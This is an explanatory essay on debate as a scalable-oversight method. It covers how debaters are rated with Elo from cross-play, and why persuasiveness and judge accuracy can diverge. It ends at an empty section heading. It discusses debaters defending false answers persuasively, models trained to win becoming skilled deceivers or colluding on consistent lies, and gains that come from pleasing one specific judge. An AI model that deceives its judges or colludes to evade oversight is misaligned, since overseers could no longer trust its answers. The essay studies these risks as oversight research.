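# Does debater persuasiveness track judge accuracy? Elo ratings, cross-play win rates and the advantage of arguing for the truth

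## Debate before a weaker judge, and the claim that truth is easier to argue

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided. Two AI models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, and researchers have since tried it with people, language models, and both together.

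The proposal responds to a problem with how developers train language models today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model toward outputs that score well. This works when people can tell a good output from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that when they can't, training rewards a model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of asking a model for a long report on a scientific question. A reader who doesn't understand the science cannot reliably reward the more accurate of two drafts. Researchers call the search for training signals that stay accurate in such cases scalable oversight.

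A second model can help by pointing out flaws in the first model's answer, but the reader may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, and the criticism can have flaws of its own. In debate, criticism and reply therefore continue until the disagreement comes down to something the judge can decide.

### One debate from start to finish

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a transcript that shows the parts of a debate in order. The question comes from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The question is who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters of a science-fiction story about a boy called Eddie. In both possible answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbor and goes hiking with him. In the correct answer, they look for radioactive rock, find none and eat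 lunch. In the other, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

The experimenters assign each debater one answer to defend, regardless of what the debater believes. The debater with the correct answer is on the true side, and its opponent is on the false side. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and what the debaters write.

The debate runs for three rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds, and each can write up to 150 words. They can quote the story, and a program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations.

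In the opening round, the true side quotes a line in which the pair have "hiked and searched most of the forenoon". The false side quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. Eddie does give that explanation in the story, so the quotation alone looks like good evidence. The true side then objects that he gives it later, over dinner, after Teena's mother asks him what a radioisotope is. The false side replies that the hike "doubles as an educational journey", and in the last round falls back on claiming that Teena goes on learning throughout the story. The human judge reads the whole transcript and chooses the prospecting answer with 85% confidence.

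The debater arguing for the false answer was wrong about when Eddie spoke. A judge without the story could not have noticed this, but the opposing debater could. Khan and colleagues remark that a single advocate could easily have found convincing quotations for either answer.

Some researchers have debaters take turns instead of writing at once, or let the judge ask questions between rounds or stop the debate early. Assigning sides is a larger departure from the original design, in which the debaters state their own answers and may agree. Irving and colleagues saw letting debaters choose their answers as an advantage because nobody has to lie. In their own experiment, they still made one player honest and the other a liar, because if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy and a debater trained to play well would learn it. The same reasoning applies to most later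 work. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also study an intermediate version, open debate, in which one debater defends its own answer and the other must oppose it.

### Consultancy and direct answering

To find out what the argument between debaters adds, experimenters need something to compare it with.

In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for one of two answers without an opponent, and the judge can question it before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced this protocol as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one non-expert faces one expert who may be misleading them. The consultant has to argue for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right on half the questions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes consultancy fairly easy to beat. A model in ordinary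 use would presumably argue for the right answer more often.

In direct answering, the judge hears no argument. This is the more demanding of the two comparisons, because a debate that leaves the judge no more accurate than direct answering has contributed nothing. Direct answering is easier to improve on in a hidden-text task, such as the one about Teena, because the judge starts out close to guessing. It can be harder to improve on in a same-information task, where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable, because the judge may already know many of the answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly argues that unless experimenters record what the judge believed beforehand, high accuracy after a debate may only reflect what the judge already knew.

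### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the assumption that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The reasoning is that a liar has to defend every part of a false account, whereas the opponent needs to expose only one part.

Their clearest example is a debater who claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can check whether a given number is prime but cannot count them all. So the debater must also state how many lie in the lower half, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about forty splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge checks. This process exposes any false total, and the judge only has to do some addition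 and subtraction and one primality test.

In this example, a short exchange replaces an enormous calculation because the opponent chooses which part to examine. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work similarly on ordinary questions, such as whether someone should go on vacation to Alaska or Bali. Bali looks better until one debater points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and looks better again once the other mentions expedited service. The judge has heard only one of very many possible lines of argument, but if each debater picked its strongest available reply at every step, the outcome is evidence about how the other lines would have gone.

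A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that at every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that training a model against copies of itself will get close to such an equilibrium. There are proofs of something like this for idealized judges. *AI safety via debate* shows that, with optimal play, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation would take. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the player arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected payoff, even when that player's computing time is limited.

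Neither result covers a human reader or a language model judging arguments in English. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical question to test in each setting, and admit that their hope about near-optimal play is "far from a solid argument".

The claim that truth is easier to argue certainly fails in individual debates. In another transcript from Khan and colleagues, the question is what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. He is there to find a source of protein, but the false side quotes a speech about scouting for thrill-seeking tourists and attributes it to him. The speech is in the story, but the narrator makes it. The true side said so twice but never quoted the surrounding lines, which would have shown who was talking, and the judge narrowly chose the wrong answer. Blaming the loss on a debater who missed an available refutation saves the claim only if better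 debaters would have done better for the true side, which nobody can assume in advance.

### Why winning has to go with truth

Debate training is zero-sum and rewards whichever model the judge picks. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* explains that training updates the debaters but not the judge. Training therefore pushes the debaters toward whatever persuades that particular judge, and truth affects the process only by influencing the verdict.

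Training debaters to win could produce skilled deceivers, a worry that Irving and colleagues raise themselves. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but that reward would need some test of honesty, and without one the two models could agree on a consistent set of lies. Keeping the game adversarial gives each debater a reason to expose the other. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives much the same answer, saying that the opposing debater has to point out the manipulation and that the judge can refuse to credit debaters who break the rules of good-faith argument.

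For that to work, the opponent must be strong enough. A debater far better than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, which is why the original proposal trains a model against a copy of itself. Self-play keeps the debaters evenly matched throughout training, but the gap between them and the judge widens as training proceeds. The method therefore needs the true side to usually win today and to keep winning at least as often after the debaters have become much better at persuasion.

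### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that debate "works better with stronger debaters" may have any of these in mind:

- Stronger debaters win more debates.
- The true side has an advantage: when two equally strong debaters meet, the judge picks the correct answer more than half the time.
- The advantage of the true side grows as debaters get stronger.

If wins are the measure of strength, the claim that stronger debaters win more is true almost by definition, although wins could still prove too erratic to measure anything. Irving and colleagues' assumption predicts that the debater arguing for the truth has an advantage. The further claim that this advantage grows as debaters improve is the one that would make their improvement at winning lead to better verdicts.

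A small example with invented numbers shows that a debater's persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy need not rise together. When a debater called Weak argues against a copy of itself, the judge picks the correct answer 70% of the time. A debater called Strong beats Weak in 75% of their debates, with each arguing for the correct answer equally often. These numbers don't determine how accurate the judge is when Strong argues against a copy of itself. The table shows three possibilities.

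| | Advantage grows | Advantage stays level | Advantage shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong beats Weak when arguing the true side | 93% | 89% | 86% |
| Strong beats Weak when arguing the false side | 57% | 61% | 64% |
| Strong's win rate against Weak, both sides averaged | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Judge accuracy, Weak against Weak | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge accuracy, Strong against Strong | 80% | 70% | 60% |

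(The bottom row follows from the others if every debater has a fixed skill on each side and the gap between two skills sets the odds, which is also the assumption behind Elo ratings.)

In all three columns, Strong wins more than Weak and the true side is ahead. But replacing Weak with Strong raises the judge's accuracy by ten points in one column and lowers it by ten in another. In the middle column, Strong's extra skill helps it equally on both sides, so the gains cancel when Strong debates itself and accuracy does not change. Strong's overall win rate against Weak is therefore not enough to tell whether accuracy will rise, fall or stay the same.

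The same numbers illustrate why debaters need to be evenly matched. In the middle column, the judge is right 89% of the time when Strong argues for the truth against Weak, but only 39% of the time when Strong argues against it. The average, 64%, is lower than the judge's accuracy when two copies of Weak debate. Experimenters therefore usually measure judge accuracy in self-play and use cross-play (debates between different debaters) to compare strength.

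The growth claim may not always hold. Michael and colleagues expect skill in arguing the false side to rise along with skill in arguing the true side, and they warn that there may be strong dishonest strategies no debater has yet discovered. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as amplifying whatever the judge brings to it. Better arguments lead toward the truth when the judge revises mistaken views once someone exposes them, but a judge who welcomes arguments that flatter an existing bias gives better debaters more to exploit. The essay suggests, as only an intuition, that debate may help above some threshold of judging ability and do harm below it. If so, the growth claim could hold for one judge and fail for another with the same debaters. It could also fail because of the arguments themselves, for example when one is so tangled that the true side cannot locate its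 flaw.

### Strength as the judge's approval

All of this depends on measuring how strong a debater is. The natural measure is how often its arguments lead the judge to the right answer, but that requires an answer key, and debate is meant for questions on which nobody has one. A developer who had the right answers could train the model on them directly and would have little need for a judge.

Khan and colleagues define a debater's persuasiveness as how often the judge picks the answer it defends. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping sides, and the results are averaged. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. The measure is also close to what training would increase, since a debater in training is rewarded when the judge picks its answer. Kenton and colleagues did not train their debaters, so they use persuasiveness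 as a stand-in for training. They note that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters whose training has converged, so a comparison among untrained debaters is indirect evidence at best.

Experimenters need an answer key to learn whether a judge's approval tracks accuracy. They therefore choose questions that somebody can already answer, such as questions about a story the judge hasn't read, and don't use the key when measuring how persuasive a debater is. If judges are right more often on these questions when the debaters are more persuasive, a developer has some reason to rely on persuasiveness where there is no key. This inference is only reliable to the extent that the new questions and judges resemble those in the experiment. A debater that wins easily before one judge may do so with tactics that another would see through.

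## Rating debaters from their wins against each other

A win rate compares two debaters. To place more than two on one scale, experimenters have them debate each other, then give each debater a single number, its rating, so that the ratings together account for who beat whom and by how much. Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters this way, mainly with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Kenton and colleagues rated five, mainly with Gemini Pro 1.5, and made different choices at almost every step.

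### Choosing the questions

The ratings can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, but they depend on the questions. If the judge could always tell which answer was right, every debater would win all its debates on the true side and lose all its debates on the false side. Every win rate would then be 50% and all the ratings would be equal, however much the debaters differed in skill. For the ratings to reflect skill, arguments must be able to change the verdict, which requires a judge who is unsure of the answer and two answers that a debater can plausibly defend.

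Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of readers answered correctly after 45 seconds with the text. They paired each correct answer with the wrong answer that readers found most tempting. For cross-play they used 291 of these questions, with at most five per story. They measured judge accuracy on 400 other questions, because a link between ratings and accuracy on the same questions might have come from quirks of those questions.

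Kenton and colleagues drew equally on several collections of questions, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. This broader set shows whether a ranking holds beyond short stories. But a debater who is good at picking quotations may not be good at checking a calculation, and a single overall rating mixes such skills, so they also rated the debaters separately for each type of task.

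Debaters can also be rated on questions that have no agreed answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, rated four models on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions. Judge accuracy could not be computed on these questions, but the ratings required only the judge's choice of winner in each debate.

### Making debaters of graded strength

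The simplest way to get debaters of different strength is to use different models. But the number of models is limited, and any two differ in many ways at once, so experimenters also make stronger and weaker versions of the same model.

In best-of-N, the debater writes N drafts of an argument and a second model, the preference model, selects the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model, which, like the judge, could not read the story. Both debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's argument isn't available when the preference model chooses. Instead, it sees each draft next to a stand-in reply that only asserts that the other answer is better. The debate uses the draft that makes the preference model most likely to choose the debater's answer.

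With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing the best of 16 drafts won 77% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo writing a single draft. Going from 16 drafts to 32 did not help GPT-4-Turbo, which won 49.5% of its debates against the 16-draft version. Khan and colleagues suspect that the setting they used to vary the 32 drafts made them too different from one another.

A weakness of this procedure is that the same model served as the preference model and the main judge, so the debater's arguments were selected by the model that would judge them. When other models judged the same transcripts, the best-of-16 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo won less often, with a win rate of 73% when Claude 2.1 judged and 64% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Most of the gain carried over to Claude 2.1, but part of the gain from best-of-N is skill at pleasing one particular judge.

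Kenton and colleagues instead showed the debater model all four of its drafts and asked it which was most persuasive. They had no access to the model's probabilities, and they thought it sounder to compare the drafts with each other than with a stand-in reply. They used the debater model because they expected it to be the best available judge of the drafts. When the debater and the debate's judge are different models, this also avoids testing drafts on the judge.

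Khan and colleagues also used critique-and-refinement, in which a critic model that can read the story writes several short critiques of a draft, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater uses it to rewrite the draft. This improved on a single unrevised draft but helped less than best-of-N. Claude 2.1 choosing among four drafts won 57% of its debates against Claude 2.1 revising with the best of 16 critiques, even though choosing among drafts took far fewer model calls. Khan and colleagues conclude that writing a useful critique is harder for these models than recognizing a good argument. Adding transcripts of earlier debates to the debater's prompt barely helped.

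Khan and colleagues combined the two methods in various amounts to turn four models into 20 debaters: seven versions each of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and an unmodified Claude 1.3. Each debater used the same prompt on both sides, except for the answer it had to defend. A separate prompt for the false side, with advice on deception, would have required knowing which answer was correct. When the researchers tried one, the debater often admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

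### Deciding who meets whom

In a round-robin tournament, every debater meets every other. This was practical for Carro and colleagues, who had four debaters and therefore six pairings. But the number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of debaters, and 20 debaters make 190. With 291 questions and two assignments of sides, each pairing takes 582 debates, or about 110,000 in total. A single debate can also require many drafts. Khan and colleagues generated three drafts for every one they needed, to allow for drafts that broke the word limit, so a three-round debate between two best-of-16 debaters took 288 drafts.

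Khan and colleagues chose a Swiss tournament instead, a format used in chess. The experimenter first ranks the debaters by a rough guess of their strength, and each debater meets its nearest neighbor on the list. Each pair debates with both assignments of sides, and the overall winner gets a point. The experimenter then sorts the list by points, and each debater meets the nearest neighbor it hasn't played. The usual number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of debaters, rounded up, which is five for 20 debaters. They stopped after four because the ratings already looked representative and a fifth round would have cost more than it was worth. With ten pairings a round, the tournament covered 40 pairings, about a fifth of those possible.

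The argument for pairing debaters with similar ratings is that close contests are more informative, because a small error in the measured win rate changes the estimated rating gap less. On the scale that Khan and colleagues used, a win rate of 51% instead of 50% changes the gap by 7 points, while 91% instead of 90% changes it by 20.

A Swiss tournament also produces some uneven matches. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 won its first two rounds against other versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which put it among the leaders on points. In the third round it met GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 and won only 18% of their debates. A few such mismatches are useful because they directly compare debaters from the top and bottom of the scale. Without them, the rating gap between the strongest and weakest debaters would be a sum of many small gaps, each with its own error.

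A round-robin's main advantage is that it provides more results for checking the ratings. Twenty debaters' ratings have 19 independent gaps between them. A full round-robin would have supplied 190 results to test those gaps, while the Swiss tournament supplied 40. A round-robin's pairings also don't depend on a judge's earlier verdicts. Khan and colleagues later had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same transcripts, but GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts had already determined which debaters met.

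Kenton and colleagues instead had each debater write only opening arguments, then showed the judge 512 pairs of them, about 50 for each of the ten possible pairings if the sampling was even. An opening argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so the experimenter can save work by reusing it against any other debater. But debaters never have to answer objections, so the ratings don't measure skill at refutation, which matters because the case for debate rests on lies being easy to refute.

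### Swapping sides and answer positions

For one pairing and one assignment of answers, a debater's win rate is

win rate = (questions on which the judge picks this debater's answer) / (all questions).

Having the debaters swap sides corrects for one answer being easier to defend. If debater 1 always had the easier answer, it might win 70% of its debates against an equally skilled opponent. After swapping, it would win 30%, and the two rates average to 50%, as they should for equally skilled debaters. From here on, "win rate" means this average.

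Having debaters argue both sides of each question prevents one of them from getting more of the easy assignments, which can happen by chance when sides are chosen at random and there are few questions. Random assignment would take fewer debates and give the same average in the long run.

The judge may also favor an answer because it comes first or second. Khan and colleagues therefore showed the judge each transcript twice, exchanging the labels and the order of the arguments the second time. They had kept the letters A and B and the debaters' names out of the prompts, so the arguments made sense in either position. With both kinds of swap, each pairing produced 1,164 verdicts.

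Kenton and colleagues ran new debates for the reversed order and found no significant change in the judge's average accuracy, only slightly less variation. They recommend randomizing the position instead, which halves the amount of judging. This is sound with many questions, because a preference for the first answer then helps each debater about as often as it hurts. Experimenters should avoid always putting the correct answer first, because a judge that favors first answers would then seem more accurate than it is. Each debater's win rate would stay balanced, however, because the debater would still argue for the first answer half the time.

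Swapping the debaters' order after a debate only works if they wrote simultaneously. When they take turns, the second debater replies to the first, so swapping their texts produces nonsense. Carro and colleagues ran both kinds of debate and alternated which model went first in the turn-based ones.

### From win rates to ratings

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess players. It gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers determines how often one should beat the other. For debaters with ratings E1 and E2, the expected win rate of debater 1 is

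1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400)).

Debaters with equal ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated debater's expected win rate to 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. Khan and colleagues call a rating fitted to results from both sides an aggregate rating. A debater can also have a separate rating for each side, which, unlike the aggregate rating, requires the answer key.

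The Elo formula is the older Bradley-Terry statistical model in different units. In that model, each competitor has a positive strength s, and competitor 1 beats competitor 2 with probability s1/(s1 + s2), which equals 1/(1 + s2/s1). Substituting s = 10^(E/400), where E is a competitor's Elo rating, gives the Elo formula. A lead of 400 points therefore means ten times the strength, or ten-to-one odds of winning.

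Chess rating systems also adjust players' ratings after every game, because people improve and decline. A debater in these experiments is a fixed model with a fixed prompt, so the order of the debates doesn't matter, and the experimenter can fit all the ratings together after collecting the results.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every debater would leave every expected win rate unchanged. The experimenter therefore has to choose where zero lies. Khan and colleagues set Claude 2.1 with a single draft to zero, though setting the average rating to zero would have worked equally well. Across their three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated −60. At these ratings, GPT-4-Turbo should win 69% of its debates against the reference debater and 76% against GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo's negative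 rating means only that it is weaker than the reference debater.

For the same reason, every debater must be connected to every other through some chain of opponents. If two groups never met, you could add any amount to all the ratings in one group and they would still fit the results equally well. Ratings from different tournaments are comparable only if the tournaments have debaters, questions and a judge in common.

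A debater's rating describes how it does with a particular judge, and the gaps between ratings can differ greatly from judge to judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 won 18% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, 25% when Claude 2.1 was and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was, although all three judges read the same transcripts. Taken alone, these win rates correspond to gaps of 262, 188 and 144 points.

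### When no ratings fit every result

Giving each debater a single rating only makes sense if the gaps between ratings add up. If A leads B by 40 points and B leads C by 60, then A must lead C by 100. Three versions of Claude 2.1 in Khan and colleagues' tournament come close to this. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the best-of-16 version won 55.6% of its debates against the best-of-4 version, a lead of 39 points. The best-of-4 version won 58.7% against a version that revised using the better of two critiques, a lead of 61 points. These leads add up to 100 points, which predicts that the best-of-16 version should have won 64% of its debates against the revising version, and it won 63.1%.

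Sometimes no set of ratings can reproduce every win rate exactly. Suppose that A beats B in 64% of their debates, B beats C in 64%, and A beats C in 70%. A 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of 100 points, so the first two results put A 200 points ahead of C, and A should win 76% of their debates. But a 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of 147 points. The experimenter therefore has to choose ratings that come close to all three results.

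Closeness can be measured in more than one way. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimized the sum of the squared differences between the expected and actual win rates for each pairing. Kenton and colleagues used maximum likelihood, which selects the ratings under which the actual results would have been most probable. In practice they minimized the negative logarithm of that probability, which gives the same ratings. Both groups searched for the ratings with BFGS, a standard optimization algorithm that starts from a guess and improves it step by step.

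In the example, A beats B as often as B beats C, so under either method the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. On the 400-point scale, each gap is about 84 points with squared error and about 83 with maximum likelihood. With C fixed at zero, A's rating is 168 with squared error and 166 with maximum likelihood.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Expected, squared error | Expected, maximum likelihood |
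|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64% | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| B against C | 64% | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| A against C | 70% | 72.5% | 72.3% |

Both fits are off by about two percentage points on every result, but they differ from each other by less than one point. With results this close to even, the choice of method matters much less than the fact that no set of ratings matches all the results.

Each method still has advantages. Squared error is easy to explain and directly measures how far the expected win rates are from the actual ones. Maximum likelihood makes each debater's expected number of wins equal its actual number. In the table, A's expected win rates of 61.7% and 72.3% add up to 134%, as do its actual rates of 64% and 70%. Maximum likelihood also handles pairings with different numbers of debates, because it can count each debate once, whereas a plain sum of squared errors gives a win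 rate from ten debates as much weight as one from a thousand. This didn't matter for Khan and colleagues, whose pairings all had the same number of debates. Kenton and colleagues had far fewer debates per pairing and report that maximum likelihood worked better with so few. Neither method can produce a finite rating gap for a pairing in which one debater wins every debate and has no other opponents, because the fit keeps improving as the gap grows.

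They also replaced the 400 in the formula with 500, which only changes the unit. A gap of 250 points on their scale is equivalent to 200 points on the 400-point scale, and both mean an expected win rate of 76%. Multiplying a gap on their scale by 0.8 converts it to the other. The 83-point steps in the example would be 104 points on theirs, so overlooking the scale would cause a far larger error than choosing the wrong fitting method could. Even after conversion, ratings from the two experiments aren't comparable, because the judges, questions and reference points differ.

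### How precise the ratings are

A measured win rate depends partly on luck. Khan and colleagues ran 582 debates in one of their pairings. If those debates were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about two percentage points, or 14 rating points. With 50 debates, the standard error would be seven percentage points, or about 50 rating points. The uncertainty of a fitted rating is harder to work out by hand, because each rating depends on the results of many pairings.

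Both groups therefore used the bootstrap. The experimenter randomly draws a new set of results from the actual ones with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Fitting ratings to this new set gives slightly different numbers. After many repetitions, the range that holds the middle 95% of a debater's ratings is its 95% confidence interval. Khan and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times and Kenton and colleagues 500 times. Further repetitions would make the ends of the interval steadier, but narrowing it would require more debates.

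Verdicts on the same question, with sides and positions swapped, are not independent, and neither are debates about the same story. Drawing single verdicts as if they were independent would usually make the intervals too narrow, and drawing whole questions or whole stories avoids this. The reference debater's rating is zero in every repetition, so on a chart it appears to have no uncertainty, but the uncertainty about its strength is included in the other debaters' intervals.

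Ratings can have narrow intervals and still describe the debaters poorly. In the example of A, B and C, a million debates per pairing would shrink the intervals to almost nothing, but the expected win rates would still be two points off. Finding such a misfit requires comparing expected and actual win rates for each pairing.

Khan and colleagues also checked their ratings against TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft researchers developed for matching players in online games. TrueSkill estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.998 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 0.997 with Claude 2.1 and 0.989 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and both systems ranked the debaters in the same order. Khan and colleagues reported Elo ratings because they are more common in language model research. Both systems start from the same verdicts and give each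 debater a single overall skill, so their agreement isn't evidence that one number is enough to describe a debater.

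## Separate ratings for the true and the false side, and what they imply for accuracy

Judge accuracy depends on the gap between a debater's results on the true side and on the false side. An aggregate rating mixes the two, so predicting accuracy requires a separate rating for each side. Kenton and colleagues treated each of their five debaters as two players, one for each side, and fitted ratings to all ten. Khan and colleagues did the same with their 20 debaters.

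### Two players for each debater

A debater's correct rating, C, describes how it does when it defends correct answers. Its incorrect rating, I, describes how it does when it defends incorrect ones. Its truth advantage is the difference:

A = C − I.

Every debate has one debater on each side, so a correct rating only ever competes with an incorrect rating. When debater 1 argues for the truth against debater 2, the Elo formula gives debater 1 an expected win rate of

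1 / (1 + 10^((I2 − C1)/400)).

When the two debaters swap sides, they produce a second win rate, which depends on the second debater's rating for the true side (C2) and the first debater's rating for the false side (I1). The 40 pairings in Khan and colleagues' tournament therefore supplied 80 win rates. The zero point of the rating scale is still arbitrary, but moving it shifts every rating by the same amount, so no debater's truth advantage changes.

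Results from a single pairing determine the sum of the two debaters' truth advantages, but not each advantage separately. They fix C1 − I2 and C2 − I1, which add up to A1 + A2. If that sum is 400 points, both debaters might have an advantage of 200, or one might have 300 and the other 100. If a third debater meets both of them, the three pairings give three such sums, which are enough to determine all three advantages.

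Splitting the results also makes each rating less precise. Kenton and colleagues had only about 26 debates for each pairing and assignment of sides. A win rate of 76% measured on 26 debates has a standard error of about eight percentage points, or roughly 80 rating points on the usual 400-point scale. The ratings are more precise than that because the fit combines results from several pairings, but the truth advantage is the difference between two ratings and so carries the uncertainty of both.

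### Why overall strength drops out

In self-play, both debaters have the same pair of ratings. The copy on the true side competes with rating C and the copy on the false side with rating I. The judge is correct whenever the true side wins, so the expected accuracy is

1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400)).

The judge's accuracy depends only on the truth advantage, so even a gain of 500 points on both sides would leave accuracy unchanged.

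| Truth advantage | Odds of a correct verdict | Expected judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |

Each additional 100 Elo points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, but the gain in accuracy shrinks from 14 percentage points to 12 and then to 9. Accuracy can therefore level off while the truth advantage keeps growing steadily. The conversion also depends on the scale. On the 500-point scale that Kenton and colleagues used, an advantage of 200 points means an accuracy of 72%.

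Winning depends on a different combination of the same two ratings. Against debater 2, debater 1 has a lead of C1 − I2 on the true side and I1 − C2 on the false side (either can be negative). The Elo curve is symmetric around 50%, so the two win rates average more than 50% exactly when the two leads add up to more than zero. Rearranged, the condition is

C1 + I1 > C2 + I2.

One debater is more persuasive than another if its ratings for the true and false sides have a higher sum, but judge accuracy depends on the difference between the two ratings. The sum and the difference can vary independently, so a more persuasive debater can make the judge either more or less accurate.

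Suppose a weak debater has a correct rating of +100 and an incorrect rating of −100, and a developer can replace it with any of three stronger debaters, called Even, False-leaning and True-leaning.

| Debater | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Truth advantage | Win rate against the weak debater | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | +100 | −100 | 200 | 50% | 76% |
| Even | +200 | 0 | 200 | 60% | 76% |
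| False-leaning | +150 | +50 | 100 | 62% | 64% |
| True-leaning | +250 | −50 | 300 | 59% | 85% |

The Even debater gained 100 Elo points on each side, so it wins more debates, but the judge is no more accurate than before. The False-leaning debater also improved on both sides, but more at defending wrong answers. It beats the weak debater and lowers the judge's accuracy by 12 percentage points.

The three stronger debaters all have ratings that sum to 200, so each would win half its debates against the others. A developer without an answer key would see three equally good debaters. If the developer went by results against the weak debater, False-leaning would look slightly better than the other two. This is because a debater that wins 76% of its debates on the true side and 24% on the false side has more room to improve on the false side, so a large improvement there raises its average more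 than the same improvement on the true side.

A large truth advantage can also come from a debater that gives up whenever it has to defend a wrong answer. Its incorrect rating is then very low, and the judge is right almost every time. With a correct rating of +100 and an incorrect rating of −700, the expected accuracy is 99%. Khan and colleagues saw milder versions of this in models trained to be honest, which tend to concede on the false side. For this reason, they advise developers to improve debaters by their Elo rating and not by judge accuracy. A model that concedes when it knows its answer is wrong is no help on questions where it doesn't know. The problem is visible in the aggregate rating, because this debater would win only 38% of its debates against the weak one. If the sum and the difference of the two ratings both go up, the correct rating must have gone up, so the judge's higher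 accuracy can't be due only to weaker arguments for the false side.

### When questions differ

The formula for accuracy uses the same truth advantage for every question, but in practice the advantage varies. Some correct answers have an obvious supporting quotation, while in cases like the debate about Tangier, the misleading evidence is easier to find than the passage that refutes it, and the truth advantage may be negative.

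Suppose that arguing for the truth gives a debater an advantage of 600 Elo points on half the questions and −200 on the other half. The mean is 200, which would predict an accuracy of 76%. But the judge is right 97% of the time on the first half and 24% on the second, or about 60% overall. The large advantage on the easy questions is mostly wasted, because accuracy there cannot go above 100%.

The effect of an improvement on overall accuracy also depends on where it falls. Another 200 rating points on the easy half would raise accuracy by about one percentage point, while another 100 on the hard half would raise it by six.

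Experimenters usually fit ratings to win rates pooled over all questions, which doesn't recover the mean of 200. If the debaters are equally strong, the pooled win rate for the true side is 60%, the fitted advantage is about 74 points, and the prediction is right. If they are unequal, the prediction can be wrong again. For example, if three debaters, each 200 points stronger than the last on both sides, all debate this mix of questions, fitting by squared error predicts an accuracy of 68% for the weakest and the strongest and 59% for the middle one. The actual accuracy is 60% for all three. The fitted ratings alone would therefore suggest differences in truth advantage that don't exist.

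Predicted accuracy therefore needs to be checked against accuracy measured in self-play. Khan and colleagues' tournament never matched a debater against a copy of itself, so the ratings were not fitted to self-play results and the comparison is a real test. The test also needs new questions, because a debater that happened to find a decisive quotation for a correct answer to an old question would benefit in both cross-play and self-play. Luck alone could then make ratings and accuracy rise together.

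This precaution matters more for the truth advantage than for the aggregate rating, because the truth advantage comes directly from how often the true side won on those particular questions. Khan and colleagues plot the truth advantage against the aggregate rating using the same debates for both. Their plot of judge accuracy uses the 400 withheld questions, so it is the better evidence.

New questions may be easier or harder. Khan and colleagues filtered both sets by the same rules, which limits the difference but can't remove it. If accuracy is a few points above the prediction for every debater, the questions are the likely explanation. If the error changes with the debater's strength, the Elo model itself is more likely to be at fault. Small errors are weak evidence in either case, because with 400 questions an accuracy near 76% has a standard error of two percentage points, or about 20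 Elo points of truth advantage.

### The truth advantage as an incentive

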